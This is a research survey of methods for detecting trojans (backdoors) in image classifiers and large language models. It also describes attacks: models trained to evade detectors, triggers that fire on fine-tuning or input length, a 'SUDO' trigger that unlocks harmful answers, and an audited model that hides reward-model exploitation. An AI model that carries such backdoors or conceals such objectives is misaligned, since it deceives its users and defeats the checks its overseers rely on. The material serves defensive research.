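These results are weaker evidence about false alarms. In most of the tests, the trojaned models were new to the detector, but the clean ones were built and trained in much the same way as the clean shadow models. An honest supplier might use a different architecture or training method, and the detector could mistake that difference for a trojan. Xu's team did test unfamiliar architectures, using networks that tell dogs from cats. They trained the detector on five architectures and tested it on a sixth,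 and the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90. Part of the drop may come from using only 64 shadow models per architecture, and the figures are imprecise because each test used only 32 models.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can train a trojaned model to evade it by adding the detector's output to the training loss. Training then reduces the suspicion score along with the errors. Xu and colleagues found that models trained this way always evaded MNTD, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Litmus patterns failed in the same way.

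As a defence, Xu's team gave the meta-classifier random weights, kept them secret, and optimised only the probe inputs. An attacker therefore has to prepare against a classifier with different random weights. Under this attack, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the nine combinations and averaged 0.89. The defender can draw new random weights for every batch of suspect models and reuse the shadow models, which take the most computation to produce.

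### Removing filters and measuring the damage

A detector can learn more from a model's behaviour by damaging the model first. *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Majurski, 2021) adapts pruning, which engineers normally use to make networks smaller by removing parts of them. Image networks contain filters, small blocks of weights that each respond to some visual pattern. If a trojaned network uses some of its filters to recognise the trigger, removing filters should affect its accuracy on clean images differently than it would in a clean network.

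In the usual version, the detector ranks the filters in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights. It removes a group of neighbours in the ranking from every layer at once, and measures the accuracy of what remains on a few clean images. It repeats this on fresh copies of the model with other groups. Fifteen pruned copies give accuracies *A*₁ to *A*₁₅, and the detector's score is

*b*₀ + *b*₁*A*₁ + … + *b*₁₅*A*₁₅,

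with coefficients fitted to labelled models. For some architectures, setting the filters to zero or trimming their extreme weights worked better than removing them.

Bajcsy and Majurski of NIST built a simple detector as a baseline for TrojAI's teams to beat. It correctly classified 69.73% of the training models in the first round and 82.41% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. It took less than 60 seconds per model on average without a graphics processor, though three of the 22 architectures in the second round took longer.

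The first round's 69.73% is better evidence that pruning reveals something about trojans than the second round's higher figure. For each architecture, Bajcsy and Majurski picked the best of 20 or more settings, and they describe no test on models kept out of the fitting. The second round had only about 50 models per architecture. A formula with 16 coefficients, fitted to 50 models with random labels, would typically classify about 75% of those same models correctly, and choosing the best of 20 settings would raise this further. With the roughly 330 models per architecture in the first round, the same formula would reach only about 59% by chance.

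### Loops in the network's activity

A detector with access to the inside of a model can also record how active each neuron is. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for neurons that tend to be active together. They ran a set of images through a network, calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons, and defined the distance between two neurons as 1 minus their correlation.

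They then used persistent homology, which TopoTrigger applies to masks, to find loops among the neurons. Suppose four neurons form a ring, with a correlation of 0.6 (a distance of 0.4) between neighbours and 0.3 (a distance of 0.7) between opposite neurons. When the method links neurons up to 0.4 apart, the neighbours form a loop. When it links neurons up to 0.7 apart, it also connects the opposite neurons, which fills in the loop. The loop's persistence is the difference between these two distances, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

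Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 trojaned digit classifiers, and found that the most persistent loop lasted significantly longer in the trojaned ones. In trojaned networks, this loop often contained a "short cut", a direct link between a neuron near the input and one near the output. Short cuts were rare in clean networks. A trigger is usually a small local pattern that early layers can recognise, and the network's final answer depends heavily on whether it is there.

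That comparison used images with the real trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. The detector instead takes a few clean images and changes them one pixel or small patch at a time to get enough variety. It summarises the resulting loops and clusters in 12 numbers, and a small classifier trained on labelled models uses them to predict whether a network has a trojan. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on four sets of networks that the team built.

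On models from TrojAI's first round, it was 0.87 for ResNets and 0.69 for DenseNets. Litmus patterns scored only 0.62 and 0.63 in the same test, far below their original paper's results. A harder population is a likelier explanation than unfamiliar trojans, since Zheng and colleagues trained the patterns on models from the same round. The networks were larger, and the triggers were randomly generated polygons instead of a fixed set of 20. The comparison may also be unfair to litmus patterns, because the team used only 500 random models in each training pass to save time.

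### Attention that moves to the trigger

Transformer language models have internal activity that is easier to interpret. In each of their many attention heads, every token divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens in the text, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. In some heads, most tokens give their largest weight to the same token, such as an emotional word or a full stop.

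In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined classifiers based on the language model BERT that judged whether reviews were positive. One trojaned classifier labelled a review beginning "Brilliant over-acting" as positive, but switched to negative when the team put the trigger word "Entirely" in front. In one of its attention heads, the tokens' attention moved from "brilliant" to "entirely", a shift the team calls attention drift.

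Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of trojaned models and 1% of clean ones had at least one head in which the trigger drew attention away from a separator, such as a full stop or comma. For heads that had focused on emotional words, the figures were 79% and 10%. Results were similar on three other collections of reviews. Most of the drift occurred in the last few layers.

Lyu and colleagues measured these rates using the real triggers, so they are not the detection and false positive rates a buyer would get. They also built a detector, AttenTD, that looks for the same drift without access to the trigger. It still has to try words that might cause the drift, so part of the search problem of trigger inversion remains.

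Attention may move in a similar way in larger models. Reese and colleagues describe a test on one clean and two trojaned versions of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. One trojaned version was trained to respond to the word "thick" and the other to "seriously". Each word received more attention in the version trained to respond to it than in the other two. The test used only five prompts per trigger.

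### Reading a trojan from inside the model

A detector might find a trojan directly if the trojan has its own recognisable representation inside the network. Reese and colleagues looked for such a representation with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the 16,384 features they found in each layer matched recognisable ideas, such as quantity or music.

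The experiment compared a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". If an autoencoder had found a trojan feature, texts with and without "playfully" should have shared fewer active features in the trojaned model than in the clean one. In several layers they did, but so did pairs of harmless texts. The difference therefore didn't come from the trigger, and the result was inconclusive.

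Linear probes gave a much clearer signal. A linear probe is a simple classifier for a layer's activity, not an input to the model. The researchers took the activity at the last token of each text and averaged it over texts that activated the trojan, then over texts that did not. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, and the probe scores a new text by how far its activity extends in that direction. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). A text with activity (2.5, 4) then scores 5, and one with (1.2, 0) scores 2.4, so the first looks more like a triggered text.

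They trained a probe at every layer for each trojan in 40 language models made for the April 2024 round. With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the mean AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. For almost all the trojans, performance stopped improving after the fourth of the 32 layers, so the trigger's signal appears early and persists through the later layers. The scores were just as good when the ordinary texts ended with the last word of the trigger, so the probes were not merely detecting that word.

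These AUCs are not comparable with those of the other detectors, because they give the probability that a triggered text outscores an ordinary one in a model already known to be trojaned. Training the probe also requires examples with the trigger, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger won't have. A buyer who has recovered it by trigger inversion could use a probe to block triggered inputs while the model is running, although the probe might miss the real trigger if the recovered one works differently inside the network.

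## What do interactive simulations and human inspectors add?

Most of the detectors described so far report whether a network contains a trojan without showing how the network stores it. In *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations*, Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2021) studied how trojans are stored in networks small enough to draw on a screen. Other researchers have tested whether people can recognise a trigger from software-generated pictures.

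### A network small enough to watch

NIST's Neural Network Calculator is a web page built on TensorFlow Playground, a teaching program that trains small networks in a browser. It shows a square of orange and blue dots and a diagram of a network that predicts each dot's colour from its position. The user can choose the dot pattern, add noise, set the number of layers and neurons, and change training settings such as the learning rate. Each experiment takes seconds and needs no graphics processor.

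A trojan in the Calculator is a small region where the dots have the wrong colour. For example, a few orange dots may form a circle inside a blue disc. A network trained on this pattern learns to answer "blue" in most of the disc but "orange" inside the small circle, so the trigger is a position. The stop sign with a yellow square is similar, because adding the square moves the picture to a different point in the space of possible images, where the trojaned network has learned a different label.

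Bajcsy and colleagues provided nine trojans in four dot patterns:

| Trojan | Dot pattern | Planted region |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Disc inside a ring | One orange circle |
| T2 | Disc inside a ring | One orange circle, 2.25 times the size of T1 |
| T3, T4 | Chequered squares | One orange square |
| T5 | Chequered squares | One blue square |
| T6 | Chequered squares | Two orange squares |
| T7 | Two round clusters | One circle in each class |
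| T8 | Two interlocking spirals | Four orange curves |
| T9 | Two interlocking spirals | Four curves in each class |

The memory buttons work like those on a pocket calculator, but they store, recall, add and subtract whole dot patterns or sets of network weights. A user can train a network on a trojaned pattern, store the network, then load the clean pattern and see how the stored network handles it. The Calculator can also generate new dots from the same pattern and average several networks, which helps to separate the effect of a trojan from chance. Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron (2024) later added cryptographic trojans in *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*.

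### Counting the states of a layer

Bajcsy and colleagues wanted to measure how much of a network's capacity each class uses. They treated a neuron as on if its output is positive and off otherwise. A layer's state is the pattern of neurons that are on for a given dot, so a layer with *k* neurons has 2ᵏ possible states. With two neurons, the possible states are 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Suppose the blue dots put a two-neuron layer into these four states 50%, 25%, 25% and 0% of the time. These percentages form the histogram of states for the blue class. Entropy measures how evenly the class uses the states:

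H = −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits,

where *q*ᵢ is the share of the class's dots that produce state *i*, and states that never occur add nothing. The maximum for four states is 2 bits, when each occurs 25% of the time. If every blue dot produced the same state, the entropy would be zero.

The Calculator compares this histogram with an ideal one in which the classes divide the states equally. With *m* classes and *n* states, each class gets *n*/*m* states and uses each of them with probability *m*/*n*. The standard measure of the difference between two histograms is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

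D = Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the ideal share. It has no defined value if a class uses a state outside its allotted share, and calculating it requires deciding which states belong to which class. Bajcsy and colleagues avoided both problems by assuming that *p*ᵢ is *m*/*n* for every state that actually occurs. Their modified divergence is

D̂ = Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ − log₂(*m*/*n*),

which is the same as log₂(*n*/*m*) − H. They call this the layer's inefficiency for that class.

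In the example, two classes share four states, so an equal share is two states each and the blue class's inefficiency is log₂ 2 − 1.5 = −0.5. Unlike the ordinary divergence, the modified one can be negative. The blue class uses three states, more than its equal share, and Bajcsy and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the layer has too few neurons. If the layer had a third neuron that never switched on, there would be eight possible states, but the blue dots would still use three. The inefficiency would rise to log₂ 4 − 1.5 = 0.5, so each idle neuron adds one bit.

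The modified version is also easier to compute, because the program stores only the states that occur. A full histogram for ten classes and 100 layers of 100 neurons would take about 10³³ bytes. However, the measure does not account for whether two classes use the same states, as they might in a badly trained network, so Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the networks they compare are well trained.

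### How a trojan changes the measure

A trojaned network has to learn an exception as well as the ordinary classes, so the team expected it to use more states and have lower inefficiency. To test this, they trained one network on clean dots and another on trojaned dots, then measured both using only clean dots. For each class, they subtracted the trojaned network's inefficiency from the clean network's. A positive difference means the trojaned network used more of its capacity for that class.

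The networks had six hidden layers of eight neurons, close to the largest the Calculator allows. For T1 and T2, where the orange circle lies in the blue region, the difference was above 0.454 for blue and below −0.702 for orange. So the trojaned network used more of its capacity for blue, the class that contained the trojan, as expected, but less for orange. The idea that exceptions need extra states doesn't explain the decrease for orange.

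Enlarging the trojan by a factor of 2.25 increased the difference by a factor of 2.37 for blue and 2.24 for orange. This is some of the best evidence that the measure responds to the trojan itself, although it comes from only two trojan sizes.

The team used these results to derive a rule for detecting trojans. If the difference is clearly positive for blue and clearly negative for orange, the trojan makes the network call some blue points orange. If the signs are reversed, it makes the network call some orange points blue. If both differences are close to zero, the rule cannot detect a trojan. The threshold for "close to zero" depends on how much the inefficiency varies when there is no trojan.

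The inefficiency had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across new sets of dots generated from the same pattern, and up to about 0.46 across networks retrained from different random weights. If the inefficiencies of two separately trained networks each have a standard deviation of 0.46, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.46 × √2, or about 0.65. A difference of 0.454 could then easily be chance, and one of −0.702 would be only slightly more surprising. A researcher can reduce this noise by averaging over many retrained networks, but a buyer has only the one network the supplier delivered.

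The rule worked poorly on T9, which plants trojans in both classes and produced differences close to zero. One explanation is that the two sets of trojans shift the measure in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. This is simpler than the team's suggestion that the spirals were so complex that the network had little spare capacity. It also fits better with the results for T8, which uses the same spirals but produced differences as large as those for T1 and T2 (above 0.48 for blue and below −0.769 for orange). If the trojans do cancel out, an attacker could hide a trojan from this rule by planting a second one that works in reverse.

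The simulations also showed that information about a class is spread over several layers, and that the last layers contain less evidence of a trojan. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the inefficiency of all the layers together. They also suggest grouping many networks by their inefficiency values to find the clean ones, since a buyer usually has no clean version of the suspect network to compare it with.

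A researcher can change one thing in a toy network, such as the size of the trojan, and immediately see the effect. This can reveal a possible mechanism and suggest what to measure. A toy network cannot provide an error rate for large models, because that rate depends on how much real clean models differ from one another. The Calculator handles only two classes, two-dimensional inputs and fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer.

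The measure also behaves differently in a larger network. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible states, so each of 2,500 test images could produce a different one. The entropy would then be log₂ 2,500, or 11.3 bits, whether or not the network had a trojan.

### From dots to traffic signs

Reese and colleagues report that NIST's testers later adapted the method to traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI's February 2021 round. The testers examined ResNet101, an image network with 101 layers, at 286 points. They recorded a state at every position in the image, rather than one state for a whole layer. At one of these points, the network produces 64 numbers for each cell of a 56 × 56 grid, so each cell has a pattern of 64 ons and offs. The 2,500 images of one sign produced 7.84 million patterns, of which 5.37 million were distinct.

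The testers used these counts to calculate what they call utilisation in three ways: as the share of possible states that occurred, as entropy divided by its maximum, and as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. They then looked for differences in the whole network, in groups of connected operations, and in single operations. These three levels are the hierarchy in the study's title, *Explaining Poisoned Artificial Intelligence Models Using a Hierarchical Approach*.

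The testers compared four networks, each with 17 classes. One was clean, one had a colour-filter trigger, one had two colour-filter triggers and one had two polygon triggers. Some utilisation values occurred in all three trojaned networks but not in the clean one, and the testers traced them to a few operations in the early layers. However, the four networks had learned different sets of signs and only one was clean, so some of these differences might also appear between two clean networks.

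Colour filters had the opposite effect to the one the toy networks suggested. Pictures with the Kelvin filter, which turns them mostly green, brown and orange, produced fewer distinct states in the early layers than ordinary pictures did. A colour filter removes variety from the image before the network processes it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the toy experiments measured trojaned networks on clean dots, while this test used images with the trigger. But a detector can't rely on trojans increasing utilisation.

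The testers also looked at which states occurred more than 100 times in 2,500 images of a pedestrian-crossing sign. At one early operation, clean and filtered images shared only 35 such states, and almost none of them were on the sign. Reese and colleagues take this as evidence that the trojaned network represents the two kinds of image completely differently. The small overlap is weak evidence of a trojan, though, because the filter changes every pixel and a clean network's early layers might respond similarly. Running the filtered images through a clean network would help show whether they do.

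Measuring one network took 24.5 minutes on average and up to 140.6 gigabytes of memory, but the third TrojAI round allowed about seven and a half minutes per model, and NIST's virtual machines had 128 gigabytes each. The method also needs training images, which a buyer usually lacks, and a person has to compare the diagrams by eye. The testers reported no detection rate. For now, the method is more useful for studying a known trojan than for finding an unknown one.

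### Asking people to name the trigger

A person may be able to recognise a trigger from a rough picture of it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using software that draws images showing what a network responds to. They planted 12 trojans in one network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

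| Type | Number | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Patch pasted into the image | 4 | A smiley face turns any photograph into "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | 4 | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into "ruler" | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | 4 | A fork turns any photograph into "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans were class-conditional. For the object trojans, the team used another network to find unedited photographs that contained a fork, for example, and changed the labels. The object trojans are the most realistic of the 12, since a network could learn the same kind of association from careless labelling. Planting all the trojans reduced accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

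The team first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. The team gave these tools images that already contained the trigger patch, which was a large advantage. Most still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple program that marks edges.

The main experiment used nine tools that create images from scratch. One was TABOR, which builds on Neural Cleanse. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The other four searched for patches that cause a particular wrong answer, and three of them used methods designed to produce recognisable objects instead of coloured noise. Each tool made 100 images for each trojan, and the team kept the ten that best met the tool's objective.

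The team then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from a different tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The most useful tools were generally those that searched for recognisable patches, while TABOR and two of the feature visualisation methods showed no convincing sign of helping. People did best overall when they saw the images from all nine tools, though the margin was not statistically significant. None of the tools helped people identify the style trojans. Trigger inversion similarly struggles with colour filters.

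Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but CLIP did worse and was less consistent. Inattentive participants alone therefore don't explain why some tools failed. An image can contain useful information about a trigger that neither people nor an automatic judge can easily interpret.

The test was easier than a buyer's task because the tools were given each trojan's target class and the correct trigger was always among the eight options. A buyer who didn't know the target would have to look at ten images for each of 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images from one tool, and nearly all of them would show ordinary features of the class.

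The survey also asked only about trojans that were present, so it did not measure false alarms. A person looking at images from a clean network might also see a plausible trigger in some of them. Casper and colleagues add that a planted trojan creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's answer, which probably makes it easier to find than an ordinary flaw.

### The 2024 competition

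Casper's team turned the benchmark into a competition at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the earlier record as 49% correct answers. That figure includes lucky guesses. If 42% of people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed among eight options, about 49% would answer correctly.

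In one challenge, contestants produced ten images or captions for each of the 12 known trojans, and the organisers tested each of four featured entries on 100 people. RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer without looking like the target class, set a record. Style trojans remained hard to find.

The other challenge was closer to real detection. The same network contained four more object trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret, and contestants could use any method to guess them.

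| Target class | Secret trigger | Attack success rate | Correct guesses, out of five entries |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24.2% | 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | 32.2% | 3 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 17.6% | 4 |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40.0% | 3 |

The contestants made 15 correct guesses out of 20, with no list of options to choose from. Four entries identified even a trojan that worked on fewer than one photograph in five. These results give stronger evidence than the survey did that people with good tools can find a planted trigger, although the contestants were specialists and knew there were four triggers to find.

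One contestant wrongly named boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag" and a barrel as the trigger for "drum". Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the tool had probably found something the network had learned legitimately. A person may accept such an image as a trigger because its connection to the class makes sense.

Two entries, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, identified all four triggers, and both used a clean network for comparison. TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP to translate a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the suspect network's internal activity, then measures how much moving in that direction raises the score for "drum". It does the same with an ordinary ImageNet network and lists the words with the largest differences. This largely removes features that any network associates with drums, so "carrot"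 stands out.

The other three methods used no such comparison, as Casper and colleagues describe them. This may be coincidence, since there were only five entries, but it fits the results from weight analysis, where having a public original also made trojans much easier to detect. ImageNet networks are easy to obtain, but a buyer of a specialised model may have no similar network to compare it with.

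Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's test partners, entered a method called FEUD. It reconstructs a rough image of the trigger, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw it from the rough image and the description. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's images the most realistic in the competition, but the method identified the carrot as a basket. If the description is wrong, the generator can turn a vague pattern into a clear picture of the wrong object. An inspector should test the identified object on the network before accepting it as the trigger.

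### When there is no trigger to find

People can also look for hidden behaviour that doesn't depend on a trigger. In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the model had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it did so. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model wrongly gives higher scores to a certain kind of answer, the language model can learn to give that kind of answer.

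This objective needed no trigger, because it could affect any answer where the model had an opportunity to exploit a bias. A detector that searches for a secret phrase would therefore have nothing to find. The investigators had to identify the objective itself, which is harder to express as a yes-or-no test than whether a patch changes a label.

An audit of this kind takes a lot of researchers' time, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, and it is hard to know whether it has found everything. Planting a known objective helps with the second problem, just as planting trojans helps test detectors. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a similar model so that others can test their auditing methods on it.

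### Why TrojAI excluded human inspection

NIST kept the test models on its own machines partly so that researchers could not inspect difficult ones by hand. Reese and colleagues explain that human inspection of a model's inputs and outputs was outside TrojAI's scope, because the programme was based on the assumption that a buyer would check models with automatic tools. Inspection could also have revealed what the hidden trojans did.

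The amount of work would also have been a problem. With 288 test models in the third round, an average of 15 classes per model and ten images per class, an inspector would have had to look at about 43,000 images. A buyer with one important model could reasonably spend a few days on it, and might have an expert examine any trigger that a detector reconstructs. TrojAI's scores don't show how well this would work, because its tests measured only the software.

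## How well does detection work on large language models?

A traffic-sign classifier can give only a limited number of wrong answers, so a detector can try each one as the attacker's target. That isn't possible with a large language model, which can write almost anything. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes trojans that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant what it writes about a subject, or produce code that an attacker can exploit.

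The trigger can also be almost anything. TrojAI's text triggers were always words or phrases, but *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses trojans that respond to a city, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal tone. The trojans in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) respond to the length of the input. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can spread the trigger across a conversation, or plant a trojan that activates when someone fine-tunes the model.

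| Kind of trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "mercury laboratory thermometer" |
| Two phrases together | One in the developer's instructions, one in the user's message |
| Topic | Obsessive talk about Harry Potter |
| Style | A formally worded request |
| Setting | A user in Reykjavik |
| Form | A message that reaches a certain length |
| Event | The buyer fine-tunes the model |

Fixed phrases are hard to search for too. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and gradients help less than they do with images. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that when the detector knows neither the trigger nor the target, the loss swings up and down instead of settling. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that a search also has to exclude words naturally associated with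 the suspected response, such as "magnificent" for a positive review.

Learning from labelled models is also much harder, because each one takes so many resources to make. NIST trained 209 models for the April 2024 round but released only 12 for training detectors and 12 for testing them. The October 2024 round had 11 for training and 136 for testing. A dozen training models are too few for linear weight classification or the meta-classifiers described earlier, so a team needed a good idea of what a trojan does to a language model.

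### A trigger the model could recite

The April 2024 models gave the teams such an idea by accident. The testers had chosen exact phrases as triggers and exact sentences as responses, and fine-tuned the models on many texts that contained both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues report that when given the word "mercury", the model always continued with "laboratory thermometer".

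A language model learns to predict the next token, and this model's fine-tuning data contained "mercury" followed by those two words far more often than ordinary text does. The model therefore learned to write the trigger as well as respond to it. A detector could let the model generate text freely and look for phrases that the model completed with unusual confidence.

SRI International's team turned this into a number, the memorisation score. It splits a piece of text into a prefix *x* and a continuation *y*, and calculates

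MS(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*, *y*) log [P(*x*, *y*)/(P(*x*)P(*y*))],

where P(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model writes both parts in sequence. The fraction equals P(*y* after *x*)/P(*y*), so it measures how much more likely the continuation is after this prefix than it is in general. The team estimated P(*y*) by sampling, because calculating it exactly would mean adding up its probability after every possible prefix.

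Suppose a trojaned model writes "mercury" with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and follows it with "laboratory thermometer" 90% of the time, and the overall probability of "laboratory thermometer" is also 10⁻⁵. The fraction is 0.9/10⁻⁵ = 90,000, and its natural logarithm is 11.4. The score is 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ × 11.4, or about 10⁻⁴. In a clean model that writes "mercury" equally often, "laboratory thermometer" might follow it 0.1% of the time and have an overall probability of 10⁻⁷. The fraction is then 10,000, its logarithm is 9.2, and the score is about 9 × 10⁻⁸, more than a thousand times lower.

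The two logarithms are close because the words tend to occur together even in ordinary text. Most of the difference comes from the probability that multiplies the logarithm, which is high only if the model readily writes the whole phrase.

The detector tries different places to split each text and keeps the highest score. It had an AUC of 1.00 on the April 2024 test models, six trojaned and six clean. Random scores would rank all six trojaned models above all six clean ones only about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

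However, the score measures memorisation, whatever its cause. SRI's team also used the score to find ordinary training text that a model had memorised, and it did slightly better than existing methods. A clean model may have memorised software licences or famous speeches, so the detector works only if the trojan's score stands out from theirs.

It also assumes that the trojan has a fixed wording. Suppose a trojan makes the model praise a product, and the model has a thousand equally likely ways of doing so. Each wording then has a probability of 0.1% after the trigger, no higher than that of the continuation in the clean model above. If the trigger is a topic, there is also no single prefix to test. An AUC of 1.00 on phrases that the models could recite is therefore almost no evidence that such trojans can be detected.

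### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

The Purdue team's detector, BAIT (backdoor scanning by inverting attack target), searches for the response the attacker wants from the model, not for the trigger. It relies on the same kind of memorisation. A model trained to write an exact sentence learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so once the sentence has begun, the model may finish it without the trigger.

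One of the planted responses in the team's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" Suppose a detector asks a clean model ordinary questions and forces each answer to begin with "Michael". The next word will depend on the question, and might be "Jordan" for one about basketball and "Faraday" for one about electricity. The trojaned model is likely to continue with "! He is the best!" whatever the question.

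BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the attacker's target response. For each one, it averages the model's predictions over many ordinary prompts and adds the token with the highest average probability, repeating this to build a sentence. If the probabilities stay high at every step, BAIT flags the model. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how the attacker trained the model, the expected probability of each token in the target response stays above a lower limit. In practice the detector has only a limited number of prompts, so the correct token may not have the highest average probability at some steps. BAIT therefore follows several candidates at each step and drops those where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

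This reduces the search to about 32,000 starting points for Llama 2. BAIT also works when the trigger has two parts, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message, because it doesn't need to find either part.

The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 models, about half of them trojaned. Twelve came from TrojAI, the team made 110 by fine-tuning public models, and it made the other three by fine-tuning closed models through OpenAI's service. BAIT's AUC averaged 0.98. The team also adapted five search methods to look for a trigger and a response at the same time, and these averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same two averages but reports 153 models.

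BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 on the April 2024 round. The testers then revised the round, and BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without adjustment. This is good evidence that the team hadn't simply tuned it to the first set of test models, though both versions of the round used fixed responses.

BAIT can fail when the response varies. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a Llama 2 chat model with the trigger "SUDO", which makes it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Each answer fits the request, so BAIT had no fixed sentence to find and classified the model as benign. BAIT also missed the trojans in *MetaBackdoor* that activate when the input reaches a set length. It found either no response or an unrelated one, although it correctly classified the clean models as benign. Attack designers ran both tests, and they had a reason to show that detectors miss their attacks. The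 bi-GRPO result covers only one model, but it is expected given how BAIT works.

An attacker may also be satisfied with a trojan that works only some of the time, especially if many people use the model. TrojAI's testers had required an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger in the April round. They later ran each team's best detector on models whose triggers all fell below that level. Four of these detectors had scored 1.00 on the official test. On the new models their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. In contrast, most detectors for an earlier round of question-answering models lost little accuracy in a similar test, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

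### The same trigger with a different kind of response

For the October 2024 round, the testers removed the exact responses. They used a Llama model to write an altered version of each answer in a public collection of instructions and answers. They then trained the trojaned models to give altered answers when the trigger was present and ordinary answers otherwise.

In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. Reese and colleagues found that the trojaned model generated advertisements that were not in its training data, so it had learned to advertise rather than to recite a particular advertisement.

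The detectors submitted for this round all had AUCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0. Always answering 0.5 would have given a better cross-entropy. NIST's analysts considered the results too poor for studying which trojans were harder to find. The Purdue team reports two wins in TrojAI's language-model rounds, but both of its perfect scores are for versions of the April round.

The trigger was still an exact word or phrase, so in principle a detector could have caught a model outputting it. This didn't work, possibly because instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often trains it only on the answers. The trigger then appears in the model's input many times, but the model is never trained to predict it. A single-word trigger would also leave the model little to complete. The change from fixed to varied responses removed what the successful April detectors had relied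 on, but it may not explain the whole drop, because the April and October models also differed in other ways.

### Finding an input that works

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether contestants could recover triggers when they knew the responses. According to the rules on CodaLab, the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in one language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 responses. They gave contestants all the responses and, as examples, 200 of the triggers.

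For each response, contestants submitted 20 guesses at the planted triggers, each between 5 and 50 tokens long. Recall measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers, and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how well the guesses made the model produce the response. The organisers combined the two scores to rank contestants.

Contestants found it much easier to make the model misbehave (a high REASR) than to recover the triggers the organisers had planted (a high recall). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best methods had a recall of about 0.16, and that a simple baseline did about as well by choosing random sentences similar to the example triggers. The contestants' searches therefore recovered almost nothing about the planted triggers.

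This happens because a model responds to many more inputs than its attacker intended. A search might find 20 strings of meaningless tokens that all produce the right response but resemble none of the ten planted phrases. The search would then have a REASR of 100% and a recall close to zero. Clean models also have such strings, just as clean image classifiers have adversarial patterns.

The difference between the string that the search found and the attacker's phrase also matters for repair, as it did with the triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed. If a buyer blocks only the found string, the attacker's phrase will still work.

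But some unintended triggers are effects of the trojan. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tried replacement words in trojaned models and found that they could also cause harmful answers. A detector may find a trojan through a word the attacker never used. To count this as evidence, the detector would have to check that the word has no such effect on comparable clean models.

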